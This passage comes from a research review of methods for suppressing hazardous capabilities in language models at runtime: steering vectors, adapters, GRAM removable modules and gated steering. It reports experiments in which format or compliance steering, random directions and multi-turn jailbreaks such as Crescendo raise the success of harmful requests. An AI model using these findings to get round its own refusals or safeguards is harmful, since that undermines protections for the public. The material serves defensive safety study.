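The same pattern appeared when they steered models to trust a supplied passage over their own memory. On Llama 8B, the share of answers that followed an updated passage rose from 35% to 52–57%, and accuracy without any passage stayed close to its original 49%. But when the passage was on a related topic and did not contain the answer, accuracy fell from 46% to 21–25%. Steering targeted a behaviour here but damaged something closer to a skill, since ignoring irrelevant information is part of answering questions well.

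### Harmless vectors that weaken refusal

Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Steering Externalities* that steering can weaken refusal even when it is meant only to change how answers are formatted. They built one vector that makes a model write in JSON, a structured format that other programs can read, and another that makes it more compliant. They built both using only harmless requests. The JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON answers on all three models they tested, for example from 61% to 74% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, and the compliance vector reduced refusals of harmless requests. They then gave the steered models 400 harmful requests without any jailbreak. The table shows the percentage that succeeded.

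| Model | No steering | JSON vector | Compliance vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0 | 11.5 | 16.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 2.0 | 20.0 | 38.5 |
| Gemma-7B-it | 3.2 | 15.5 | 25.5 |

An automated jailbreak method that rewrites its prompts in response to the model's answers had success rates of 71–77% without steering, 80–90% with the JSON vector, and 81–94% with the compliance vector. A later version of *Steering Externalities* reports that vectors meant to improve truthfulness and reasoning also reduce safety.

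In Goyal and Daumé's experiments, most plain harmful requests were still refused, whereas here many succeeded. One likely reason is that Goyal and Daumé chose their steering strengths partly to preserve those refusals. Checking a related property while tuning a vector can therefore protect that property in the form checked but leave it vulnerable in other forms.

Xiong and colleagues trace the effect to the start of the answer. They compared the token probabilities of the steered and unsteered models and found the largest differences in the first few tokens. These tokens usually determine whether the model refuses, because it continues from its own opening. For example, an answer that has to begin with a JSON bracket can't open with an apology, so it is less likely to become a refusal. They also report that steering moved about 60% of harmful requests into the region of activation space that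 harmless ones occupy. This figure is only a rough indication, because they drew the boundary on a two-dimensional map made with a method that distorts distances.

Even a random vector can have this effect. Korznikov and colleagues, cited by Xiong and colleagues, steered open models with random directions and with sparse autoencoder features. Random directions raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to between 2% and 27%, depending on the model. Features raised it by a further 2 to 4 percentage points, and some of the most effective features represented harmless concepts such as Portugal and brand identity. A feature that weakened refusal of one request usually did not weaken refusal of another, so a developer could not simply list the features to avoid.

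Ong and colleagues, by contrast, found that a random direction changed behaviour scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. But their test covered only six entries of the matrix, and it measured ordinary behaviour scores rather than how often harmful requests succeeded. Refusal may be more fragile than most behaviours, because a small change at the first token can turn a refusal into an answer.

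### The dispute over similarity

Researchers disagree about whether developers could use a vector's direction to predict its effect on safety. If this worked, developers could screen vectors with little compute. They would calculate the cosine similarity between each new vector and the refusal direction, and reject any vector that pointed away from refusal.

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters towards traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, and measured how often harmful requests succeeded. Depending on the trait, steering raised the success rate by as much as 57 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 50. On five of the six models, similarity to the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the differences between vectors in their effect on a simple jailbreak.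 Vectors that pointed away from refusal made the jailbreak more successful, and those that pointed towards it had the opposite effect. On the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, similarity explained only 2% of the differences.

These correlations are strong, but each is based on few vectors, apparently about nine per model, judging from the correlation and p-value reported for Qwen2.5-3B. The vectors also fall into two groups, one aligned with refusal and one opposed to it, so any other property that separated the groups would correlate with the outcome almost as well.

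Li and colleagues therefore tested whether the overlap causes the harm by subtracting the refusal direction from each vector and steering again. On the models larger than 3 billion parameters, this typically reduced the effect on attack success by only 15–25%. They suggest that refusal may involve several directions, of which they removed one, or that later layers may rebuild the part they removed. Li and Kasneci removed far more of the harm with a learned direction, which fits the first explanation. But the result would also be expected if similarity to the refusal direction were mostly a sign of something broader, such as a general eagerness to comply.

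Ong and colleagues found evidence against the check. They tested several similarity measures on the behaviours that had a working steering vector (47 to 52 per model). The best measure explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects for behaviours held out from the fit. Plain cosine similarity explained between 1% and 19%, depending on the model. They also found no sign that similarity to the refusal direction predicts the effect on refusal. A useful check would need a clearly positive correlation, but the correlation was slightly negative on all three models, and the top of its margin of error was no higher than 0.19.

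Any measure of similarity between two vectors is the same whichever comes first, so it gives a single prediction for steering A and measuring B and for steering B and measuring A. In 18–26% of the pairs where both effects were significant, the two effects had opposite signs, so that prediction must be wrong for at least one of them. On Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose its uncertainty more, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

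Both groups tested Qwen2.5-7B, so the choice of models can't explain the disagreement. On that model, similarity explained 85% of the differences in Li and colleagues' experiment and almost none in Ong and colleagues'. The two groups measured different effects. Li and colleagues recorded whether harmful requests succeeded under attack, while Ong and colleagues recorded how strictly the model refused, averaged over 96 prompts, of which only 16 gave it a reason to refuse. That averaging could hide a real relationship. But Ong and colleagues tested about 50 vectors per model, which makes it much less likely that a few extreme vectors determined their result.

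The experiments with random directions are also relevant to the dispute. A random direction almost always overlaps very little with the refusal direction, yet 387 of the 1,000 that Korznikov and colleagues tried led the model to answer at least 5 of 100 harmful requests. A similarity close to zero therefore does not guarantee safety, as Ong and colleagues also conclude, although a large negative similarity may still be a useful warning. The result does not fully rule out overlap as the cause, because strong steering magnifies even a small overlap.

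### Losses of skill

Behaviour steering can also make a model less competent. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*. They wanted Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, to refuse more harmful requests. They looked for features that became active while the model refused a request for instructions on making a Molotov cocktail, then forced the most promising one to a high value, either 10 or 12.

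| Measure (%) | No steering | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 | Safety instruction in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (Wild Guard) | 58.3 | 90.7 | 96.0 | 69.5 |
| Harmless requests refused (Wild Guard) | 6.0 | 40.6 | 68.4 | 18.1 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8 | 58.6 | 36.0 | 68.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 | 83.5 |

At the higher value, the model lost about three quarters of its above-chance score on MMLU and more than half of its score in mathematics. O'Brien and colleagues found no case of the model refusing a benchmark question, so refusals do not explain these losses. A written safety instruction left both scores almost unchanged. It reduced the success of attacks spread over several messages slightly more than steering did, but it was less effective against single harmful requests.

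The method used in 2024 held the feature at a high value for every request, whether or not it related to safety, unlike the conditional clamping that researchers have used against hazardous biology. The losses are therefore better evidence about steering every request than about conditional suppression. Raising the value from 10 to 12 increased the refusal of harmful requests by about 5 points and lowered the mathematics score by 34 points.

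A second case concerns newly learned facts. In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 facts about events after its original training. Accuracy on these facts rose from about 6% to 93%, but the model also hallucinated more. The researchers think that new facts and invented ones are similar to the model because both go beyond what it already knew, so learning new facts makes it more likely to invent others.

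They then steered the finished model against hallucination until it hallucinated no more than before the fine-tuning. At that strength, accuracy on the new facts fell from 93% to 37%, so the model showed only about a third of its gain from fine-tuning. Its MMLU score also fell. When they steered during the fine-tuning instead, hallucination came down to the same level, accuracy on the new facts was 79%, and the MMLU score was unaffected.

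This experiment targets a behaviour, but it closely resembles the problem with adjacent skills. The unwanted habit and the wanted knowledge seem to depend on some of the same internal signals, so weakening the habit also made the model worse at answering factual questions. The steered model may not have lost the facts, though. The grader checked only whether an answer matched the correct one, so a model that had become too cautious to answer would have scored as badly as one that had lost the facts.

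The harm to general skills also depends on how the vector is found. Of the five methods Goyal and Daumé compared, the most harmful was one that trains the vector directly to make the desired answers more likely. On Qwen 7B, it lowered the MMLU score from 62% to 33% and the mathematics score from 19% to 2%, while barely reducing overrefusal. The other four methods caused no statistically significant loss on these tests on any model, but with 500 questions per test, a loss of a few points would be easy to miss.

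### From behaviours to capabilities

Some of these findings should carry over to runtime suppression, because a steering vector acts on the model's activations in the same way whatever its purpose. A vector meant to suppress virology capabilities would probably also change the tone and length of the model's answers and its willingness to help, and some of those changes would likely be unrelated to biology.

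Steering a model away from hazardous biology might also weaken its refusals. The steering vector comes from a contrast between hazardous and harmless texts, which resembles the contrast that yields the refusal direction. Steering away from the hazardous side could therefore make the model process a dangerous request more like a harmless one, and so refuse it less often. If the steering only partly suppressed the model's knowledge, the model might then give more dangerous help than it did before. This is a conjecture, but a developer could easily test it by measuring refusals with the vector on and off.

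A gate would spare ordinary users from side effects, but it would not remove that risk, because steering would still apply to the requests where refusal matters most.

Goyal and Daumé's three requirements also apply to capabilities with little change. For a virology vector, general specificity would cover subjects such as history and mathematics, and control specificity would cover microbiology and medicine. Robust specificity would mean that the model still answers a microbiology question when the question is part of a long document or mentions a dangerous pathogen in passing. The experiments on hazardous knowledge have mostly tested general specificity and rarely tested control specificity.

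These numbers do not carry over to capability suppression. The 33–50% of pairs that are coupled come from 67 particular behaviours, many of which involve how much the model writes. A list of 67 academic skills might show fewer side effects, or larger ones. Ong and colleagues also kept the steering mild enough for the text to stay coherent and fitted straight lines to the results. Suppressing a capability may take much stronger steering, and a straight line predicts those effects poorly.

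To forecast damage to vaccine design, their method would need a different kind of probe, one that can tell from the activations whether the model's answer is correct. Detecting an analogy is fairly easy because it appears in the text. A developer could try to train a correctness probe on graded answers, but the activations may show little sign of error when the model is confidently wrong.

Siu and colleagues found that reasoning stayed stable, but this is similarly weak reassurance. They steered against bias, hallucination and refusal, and tested reasoning with questions from school science, physics and law. Those questions share little specialised knowledge with the steering targets, whereas virology shares a great deal with microbiology.

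## Experiments with adapters and removable modules

An adapter can be more selective than a steering vector, because what it adds depends on the activation it receives. Developers can load an adapter that makes the model worse at something it already knows, or they can store a capability in a separate module from the start and run the model without that module for most users. A suppressing adapter leaves all the knowledge in the base weights, whereas a removable module keeps most of it out. The evidence for removable modules is stronger, but developers have to build them in during training, and researchers have tested them only in small models without assistant training.

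### Subtracting one adapter from another

The most detailed test of a suppressing adapter targets a behaviour, compliance with harmful requests, and not a capability. Lowet and Kurzeja first trained adapters on refused harmful requests and successful jailbreaks, but these adapters worked poorly against new kinds of jailbreak. They then switched to training text that contains no jailbreaks, and proceeded in four steps:

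1. Claude Opus 5 wrote about 18,000 documents based on Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Most were stories about an AI character with the qualities that the constitution describes. The rest were conversations in which an assistant advises someone facing an ethical dilemma.
2. Claude Opus 5 wrote a control corpus of the same size and style, based on an invented handbook about careful work. The handbook contains nothing about ethics, and the documents deal with matters such as gardening and home repair.
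3. Lowet and Kurzeja trained a rank-4 adapter on each corpus, starting both from the same initial numbers.
4. They subtracted the control adapter from the constitution adapter.

With C for the constitution and K for the control, the subtraction gives

ΔW = B_C A_C − B_K A_K

and the model runs with W + αΔW. The difference is itself an adapter, of rank 8. It has about 426,000 parameters, in a model with more than 4 billion.

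Subtracting the control adapter is meant to remove side effects of the training itself. Fine-tuning on harmless text can weaken a model's safety training, and synthetic text also shifts the model towards a particular style. The control adapter picks up these changes without the ethical content. On its own, it made most single-message attacks more successful. Lowet and Kurzeja also applied it in reverse, with α = −1, and this weakened the model's defences too. Subtraction therefore seems to help by cancelling the changes that both adapters share, rather than by simply adding refusal.

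The adapters were trained on the base version of Qwen3.5-4B, then loaded into the chat version without further training. In the table, the figures for the subtracted adapter are averages over three training runs.

| Measure (%) | No intervention | Safety prompt | Refusal vector | Subtracted adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo attacks that succeed | 99 | 96 | 91 | 75 |
| ActorAttack attacks that succeed | 95 | 90 | 88 | 59 |
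| Harmless requests refused (XSTest) | 5 | 10 | 15 | 24 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 74 | 74 | 73 | 70 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 96 | 96 | 96 | 94 |
| Coding (BigCodeBench) | 46 | 44 | 44 | 25 |
| Tool use (BFCL) | 78 | 77 | 77 | 64 |

Both attacks use several messages. Crescendo starts with an innocent topic and escalates, while ActorAttack approaches the harmful goal through people and things connected with it. The subtracted adapter lowered their average success rate by about 30 percentage points, almost four times as much as the refusal vector did. It did even better against some single-message attacks. The success rate of CodeAttack, which disguises a request as a programming task, fell from 25% to less than 1%.

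The adapter also kept working in long conversations. Lowet and Kurzeja inserted up to 65,536 tokens from a 1908 book about horses between the safety prompt and the attack. The prompt's protection weakened as they inserted more text, and eventually the model did worse than with no prompt. The extra text made little difference to the adapter because it acts on every token.

The adapter made the model less willing to help, but a persistent attacker could usually overcome that. With the adapter loaded, three quarters of Crescendo attacks still succeeded, and the grader counted only specific and convincing answers as successes. These results do not show that the model lost hazardous knowledge, since the training text gave examples of good conduct but nothing that would make the model forget virology or chemistry.

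### Losses in coding and tool use

The improvement came with more refusals of harmless requests. Averaged over two sets of these requests, the refusal vector and the subtracted interventions raised refusals by 10–18 points. The adapter's effect varied widely between training runs, with increases of 7, 16 or 35 points on XSTest. The run with the largest increase also had the strongest defence against multi-turn attacks, so some of that defence may have come from a general tendency to refuse.

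The model lost nearly half of its original coding score, so Lowet and Kurzeja are generous in describing the losses in coding and tool use as moderate. Subtracting the control adapter recovered little of the coding loss. The constitution adapter lowered the coding score by 24 points on its own and by 21 points after the subtraction.

The lower score may reflect refusals rather than worse programming ability. Adapters trained directly on the chat version often made it refuse coding tasks. The transferred adapters in the table made it comply more often, but Lowet and Kurzeja don't report how many of the remaining failures were refusals. The small loss on MMLU doesn't show whether refusals lowered the coding score, because they took whichever of the four answer letters the model rated most probable, so it could not refuse.

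The defence does not seem to require a loss this large. Lowet and Kurzeja's hybrid method, which adds a vector scaled by a learned measurement of the activation, had a similar average effect on the multi-turn attacks after the same subtraction. It lowered the coding score by only about 8 points, but it lowered the tool-use score by 13, almost as much as the adapter did.

An operator can also adjust the adapter's strength, α. Raising α from 0.5 to 1.25 gradually increased both blocked attacks and refusals of harmless requests. A company could therefore use a low α by default and raise it for a user whose requests look suspicious. Lowet and Kurzeja designed the method for models that users reach through an interface, and did not test attackers who can inspect the adapter and optimise against it.

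### Adapters that suppress knowledge

Other researchers have trained adapters against knowledge itself, as Ashuach and colleagues did with CRISP. Ju, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning*, try to protect neighbouring knowledge by restricting what the adapter can respond to. They run the model on harmless text and find the directions that account for most of the activations entering each edited weight matrix. With P for the projection onto those directions, any activation splits into two parts:

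h = Ph + (I − P)h

The adapter receives only the second part, (I − P)h, and adds sBA(I − P)h, where s is a fixed scale. If an activation lies entirely within the protected directions, the adapter adds nothing. AlphaSteer uses the same idea to protect harmless prompts from a refusal vector.

Ju and colleagues report that their adapter kept accuracy on WMDP's hazardous questions close to chance and largely preserved performance on MMLU, overall and in the subjects nearest to the hazardous ones. But the training also teaches the model to answer with a refusal, written by another language model, that explains why the topic is off limits. A model trained this way may still have the hazardous knowledge but decline to give it.

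Gao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning*, load an adapter only when a request calls for it. They train it to produce random labels or answers such as "I don't know" on the material to be suppressed. A separate detector measures how closely each request resembles that material and sets the adapter's strength, α, accordingly. Gao and colleagues report that the method achieved the best balance of forgetting and usefulness across seven datasets. However, this graded control can affect adjacent skills, because a question about ordinary microbiology may resemble virology closely enough to partly activate the adapter.

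Gao and colleagues also wanted to handle a series of requests to forget different things. They use one adapter for all of them and add a training penalty that keeps the directions learned for each new request nearly perpendicular to those learned for the previous one. *MLUBench* (2026) instead describes using a separate adapter for each domain of knowledge, in models that process both images and text. Handling a million requests remains an open problem, according to the paper.

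In *UnHype*, a paper on image generators, Wójcik, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) point out that a fixed adapter affects every prompt and can damage concepts close to the target. They instead train a second network that generates a new adapter for each prompt. If the target is cats, a prompt for a cat produces an adapter that replaces the cat with something else, such as a forest, while a prompt for a dog produces an adapter close to zero. For a language model, the second network would need to make finer distinctions, because a hazardous request and a harmless one can concern the same virus.

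*BLADE* (2026) presents the ease of switching off an adapter as a practical benefit because it helps developers investigate faults, while *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) treats it as a weakness.

### Storing a capability in its own module

Switching off a removable module takes a capability away from the model. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposed a design of this kind but did not test it. A model would have small expert modules for subjects such as advanced virology, and would learn to activate each one when it was relevant to a question. Activation would trigger a check of the user's credentials, such as affiliation with a recognised research institution, and the system would stop the answer if the user lacked them.

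The main experimental evidence comes from a method called GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, developed it at the company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic. GRAM widens each feed-forward block of a transformer with a small group of extra neurons for every restricted domain. The block's output is

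h_out = E_core(h_in) + Σ m_i E_i(h_in)

E_core is the general-purpose part of the block, E_i is the module for domain i, and m_i is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. In the main experiment, the core had 6,400 neurons per block and each of the four modules had 640.

The label on each batch of training text determines which weights take part:

- **General text:** The core makes the prediction and learns from it. In a fifth of cases, the procedure also switches on a random module, so that the core learns to work whether or not a module is present.
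- **Virology text:** The core and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from the result, but the core learns from it only half of the time.
- **Text from another restricted domain:** The virology module is off and learns nothing.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives a simpler description of the method, in which only the virology module learns from virology text. In practice, letting the core learn from some of that text improves the model but separates virology knowledge from the core less completely.

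After training, the operator sets m_i to 0 or deletes the module. The operator can therefore change the model's capabilities for each user without changing the core weights. This is not quite runtime suppression in the usual sense, because GRAM can't be added to a finished model.

If a faulty gate doesn't load a suppressing adapter, the user gets the full capability, whereas failing to load a removable module gives the user too little. A developer could also publish the core without the restricted modules, but publishing a base model without its suppressing adapter would release the capability the adapter was meant to suppress.

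### Comparing GRAM with data filtering

These methods are naturally compared with training a model from scratch on data that leaves a domain out. Roland and colleagues report every result as a compute ratio, which is the share of its training that an ordinary model, trained on all the data, needed to predict the same text equally well. A model with a ratio of 1 predicts the text as well as the finished ordinary model, and one with a ratio of 0.5 predicts it as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training.

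These ratios can make a modest difference in prediction look large, because models improve slowly late in training. In a hypothetical case where prediction error is proportional to the number of training steps raised to the power −0.1, a ratio of 0.6 would mean an error only about 5% higher than the finished model's.

The first experiment used a model of 26 million parameters and two million synthetic children's stories on 48 topics, four of which each had their own module. The table includes two other methods. In one, adapters add each restricted topic to a model trained on the remaining topics. The other, MaxEnt, is an unlearning method that trains an already trained model to give every possible next token equal probability on text it should forget.

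| Method (compute ratio) | General topics | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Adapters on a filtered model | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM's scores were close to those of data filtering in every column. Even a filtered model scored 0.78 on removed topics, because much of what a model needs to predict a story about aliens is common to all children's stories. One prompt describes a boy who wakes to a strange whirring sound outside. The model wrote about a small, glowing alien in the yard when the alien module was on, and about tiny robots working in the fields when it was off. The second continuation is just as fluent, so a reader who saw only that text could not tell that anything was missing.

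Results on the same stories show a tradeoff between suppression and collateral damage. When the core never learned from the four restricted topics, its ratio was 0.90 on general topics and 0.69 on removed ones. When it always learned from them, the ratios were 0.97 and 0.89. A developer can choose a setting between these extremes, but isolating the restricted topics more completely also keeps the core from learning some generally useful things.

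### Virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics

The second experiment was closer to the intended use. Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens from each of four domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp. Lisp, a relatively rare programming language, stood in for specialised or proprietary code. They also included ordinary scientific papers in the general text, so that the modules could not score well merely by learning the format of a paper.

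Removing a module weakened the model in that module's domain about as much as filtering the data did, and performance on general text stayed close to that of the ordinary model. Adapters on a filtered model did about equally well. The ratio for virology was about 0.98 with the virology module on and about 0.95 with the virology adapter. Filtering needed five training runs to cover the five combinations tested, while GRAM needed one.

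The effect was fairly specific within individual sentences. In a sentence about how a herpes virus lies dormant, removal made words such as "latency" and "viral" harder to predict but hardly affected grammatical words. Roland and colleagues chose their example sentences to illustrate the effect, so the examples don't measure how often it is this specific.

The results are weaker evidence about adjacent skills. Educational web text makes up 83% of the training data and general scientific papers only 1%, so if the test text had a similar mix, a loss in immunology or microbiology would barely affect the general score. The domains are also broad. The virology data consists of virology papers, hazardous or not, and the cybersecurity data includes papers on operating systems and networking. Removing the cybersecurity module therefore removes some harmless computing knowledge by design. A developer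 who wanted to restrict only hacking would need narrower labels, and Roland and colleagues did not test whether the separation works as well with them.

### Resistance to fine-tuning

To test whether removal lasts, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 512 passages from the missing domain, about half a million tokens. This was about 1.3% of the domain text used to train the ordinary 800-million-parameter model. They repeated the passages up to 200 times and kept the version of each model that best predicted unseen text from the domain.

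Models made with filtering, GRAM and adapters all resisted recovery. MaxEnt had lowered performance on the restricted domains, but fine-tuning restored it almost to the level of the ordinary model. This is probably because MaxEnt starts from a model that has already learned the domain and mainly trains it not to output what it has learned, while the other three methods limit how much of the domain the core learns.

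The comparison covers only one unlearning method and a fairly weak attacker. Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with more data or computation would restore some capability even in filtered models. An attacker who obtains a GRAM model with its modules still attached does not need to fine-tune it.

### Larger models

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, increasing the training data along with the model. They measured the versions that keep virology and lose the other three domains. GRAM and adapters gave results close to those of data filtering at every size. Larger models fell further behind the ordinary model on the removed domains, measured by compute ratio, and recovered less of the difference after fine-tuning.

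The second trend results partly from the test's design. The attacker always had half a million tokens, but the amount of domain text in training rose with model size. Based on the reported training totals, the attacker's sample was equivalent to about 22% of a domain's training text for the smallest model and 0.2% for the largest. An attacker with a fixed amount of material would face this disadvantage, but one who could gather more might not.

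Although the compute ratio fell as models grew, Roland and colleagues note that the larger models were still better at the removed capabilities in absolute terms. Safety depends on whether a model can help someone cause harm, and a large model could do that while remaining far behind an unrestricted model of the same size.

The two largest model sizes had only one training run each. At 5 billion parameters, the researchers also changed how GRAM combines learning updates from different batches, which made its performance on virology unexpectedly high. They think GRAM would otherwise have matched the other methods on virology.

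### Combining modules

In these experiments, the adapters add capabilities to a filtered model, so removing one works like removing a GRAM module. Roland and colleagues gave adapters and modules the same number of parameters. In a smaller test with 100 million parameters, they swapped the training methods, training adapters by GRAM's rules and extra neurons by ordinary fine-tuning. The training method mattered more than the choice between adapters and extra neurons, which made little difference.

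GRAM worked better than the adapters when a user needed several domains at once. With all four GRAM modules on, virology performance stayed the same as with the virology module alone. Summing the four adapters, so that each matrix became W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₃A₃ + B₄A₄, made performance worse in every category. Each adapter had learned to work with the filtered model alone, which might explain the interference. But GRAM had also never trained with all its modules on, and Roland and colleagues have no clear explanation for its advantage.

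With removable adapters, this damage would affect trusted users, who have the most adapters loaded. Suppressing adapters would shift it to the public, because blocking virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics would mean loading three adapters for everyone. Nobody has shown that suppressing adapters interfere with each other in the same way, but a developer would have to test them in combination as well as one at a time.

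A module can also be partly on. Roland and colleagues multiplied a module's output by a number t between 0 and 1. As t increased, performance in the module's domain rose steadily to about the ordinary level, while performance on general text did not change. The adapters behaved similarly. Here t scales a capability, measured by prediction, whereas Lowet and Kurzeja's adjustable strength controls a behaviour.

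### Missing labels

GRAM depends on labels that identify which training text belongs to each domain, and a developer can't label trillions of tokens perfectly. Roland and colleagues therefore removed the labels from half of the data and trained models with 400 million parameters. Filtering and the adapter method treated the unlabelled half as general text, so their core models learned from any virology it contained. GRAM switched on the core and every module for unlabelled text and trained them all on it.

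After removal, GRAM's compute ratio on the restricted domains was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both other methods. Its ratio on general text was slightly lower, at 0.96 compared with 0.99. Roland and colleagues attribute the lower ratio on the restricted domains to absorption, which earlier research on the same kind of training had also found. Once labelled virology text has made one module good at virology, most of what the model learns from similar unlabelled text ends up in that module.

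This is GRAM's most useful advantage over filtering, the usual standard for removal. But the experiment removed labels from an arbitrary half of the data. A real classifier would more often miss unusual passages, such as a dangerous method described in a chemistry paper, and the virology module might absorb those less well. Roland and colleagues list this kind of error as an open question in their summary of the work.

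### Obstacles to practical use

All of GRAM's results measure how well a model predicts text. Roland and colleagues argue that this is a strong predictor of performance on practical tasks, but they did not test whether removing a module stops a model from planning an experiment or finding a software flaw. The models were also too small to be good at such tasks. It is therefore unclear whether a frontier model with a compute ratio of 0.6 in virology would still know enough to be dangerous.

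The models had not gone through instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Roland and colleagues say that this stage could strengthen or erode the separation. If the core learns from conversations about virology, for example, some of the capability may move into it. A developer could apply the same routing rules to the conversations, but would have to label them too. Lowet and Kurzeja's adapters kept working when moved from a base model to its chat version. This is mildly encouraging, although those adapters carried a behaviour and not a body of knowledge.

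Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and is unsure whether it will. To use it, Anthropic would have to commit to the design and choose the restricted domains before an expensive training run. A suppressing adapter is much easier to adopt, since a developer can train one for a finished model when a new concern arises. That may be why Anthropic's original description of the Fable 5 safeguard mentioned parameter-efficient fine-tuning as a possible method.

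Removing knowledge from the weights also doesn't stop a user from supplying it. When Roland and colleagues posted the work on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models can work out missing knowledge for themselves. Someone replied that a user could give a capable model a large amount of virology text and have it derive dangerous instructions, but that this would take more computation, and a company hosting the model could monitor the text. Such monitoring isn't available for a model whose weights are public.

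The hardest problem is knowledge that both dangerous and harmless work depend on. Roland and colleagues accept that some capabilities may overlap too much for any method to separate them. With GRAM, the outcome depends on where the shared knowledge appears in the training data. If general biology texts explain how viruses enter cells, the core learns this and the model keeps it when the virology module is removed. If only virology papers explain it, the model loses it with the module, even though vaccine designers need it. A company could turn the module on for a vetted vaccine laboratory, but that would also give the laboratory the hazardous knowledge, and a student without credentials would still have no access to the shared knowledge.

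## How reliably suppression switches on and holds

Run-time suppression stops a dangerous request only if the gate detects the request and the intervention then weakens the answer. If a gate caught 90% of dangerous requests and the intervention worked on 80% of those, 28% of dangerous requests would still get a useful answer. Almost all the evidence on either step concerns behaviours such as refusal and honesty, except for the experiments that clamp features on hazardous text.

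### Conditional steering

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, described a gate that reads the model's own activations. Their method, CAST, makes a model refuse harmful requests, which is a behaviour. It uses two vectors: v pushes the model towards refusal, and c represents a type of request. At one layer, CAST compares the activation h with its projection onto c:

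s = cos(h, proj_c h)

h → h + f(s) αv

Here f(s) is 1 if s passes a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. An automatic search chooses the layer, the threshold, and whether the gate fires above or below it. For the model Hermes 2 Pro, it chose layer 7 and a gate that fires when s is below 0.048. Once the gate fires, CAST keeps adding v for the rest of the answer.

Lee and colleagues built c from 4,050 harmful prompts and 4,050 everyday instructions, then tested the method on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts they had not used to build c.

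| Model | Harmful prompts refused (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8 → 90.7 | 0.0 → 2.2 |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1 → 86.2 | 5.2 → 6.0 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 → 83.3 | 1.0 → 2.4 |

Without the gate, the same vector increased refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. But the gate was tested on prompts that are easy to tell apart, such as a request to glorify suicide and a question about which countries use the euro. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues made a model answer one category of request and refuse all others. This worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions, because hate speech was more distinct in meaning from the other categories. A virology gate would probably have a harder task than either, because the requests it must separate are closer in meaning.

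### False positives in a million requests

Harmful requests are much rarer in real traffic than in a test where half the prompts are harmful, so a false-positive rate of 2% may seem acceptable in the test but be too high in deployment. In a hypothetical million requests, 200 seek the target capability and the gate catches 180 of them. The table shows what happens to the 999,800 harmless requests at three false-positive rates, the last of which is the rise in refusals that CAST caused on Qwen.

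| False-positive rate | Harmless requests hit | Share of flagged requests that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 0.012% | about 120 | 60% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 15% |
| 2.2% | about 22,000 | 0.8% |

In the first row, the gate fires on 300 requests, or 0.03% of traffic, the same share that Anthropic estimated for its safeguard in Fable 5. A gate that caught 20 dangerous requests and 280 harmless ones would also fire on 0.03% of traffic, so the share alone doesn't measure accuracy.

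The expected damage is the number of harmless requests that trigger suppression multiplied by the average harm to each. If suppression makes a correct answer 30 percentage points less likely, then over a million harmless requests it would cause about 36 extra wrong answers at a false-positive rate of 0.012%, and about 300 at 0.1%. If it made a correct answer only 3 points less likely, it would cause about 30 even at the 0.1% rate. Developers can therefore reduce the damage by making the gate more accurate or by making the intervention less damaging to harmless requests.

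False positives may also be concentrated in one field, which an average rate doesn't show. If all 120 came from 10,000 microbiology requests, the rate for microbiologists would be 1.2%, a hundred times the overall rate of 0.012%. Long tasks are also more likely to have a false positive, because an AI agent may call the model hundreds of times. If errors were independent, a harmless task with 200 calls would have a 2.4% chance of at least one false positive at a rate of 0.012%, and an 18% chance at 0.1%.

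Small tests cannot show that a gate's false-positive rate is very low. Even if a gate made no errors on 500 harmless prompts, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.6%. A developer would need about 25,000 harmless prompts without an error to show with similar confidence that the rate is below 0.012%.

### Reducing the harm of a false positive

In *Steering Without Side Effects*, Cooper Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) tried to make each false positive less harmful. They steered Llama-2-7B-Chat only on suspicious prompts to make it resist jailbreaks, which is again a behaviour rather than a capability. Steering strongly enough to improve safety could lower the model's score by about one point on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation. They compare this loss to the effect of halving the computation used in the model's original training.

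Their method, KL-then-steer, first trains the model to give its normal answers to harmless prompts while a steering vector is active. The training minimises

E[KL(p_v(x) ‖ p(x))]

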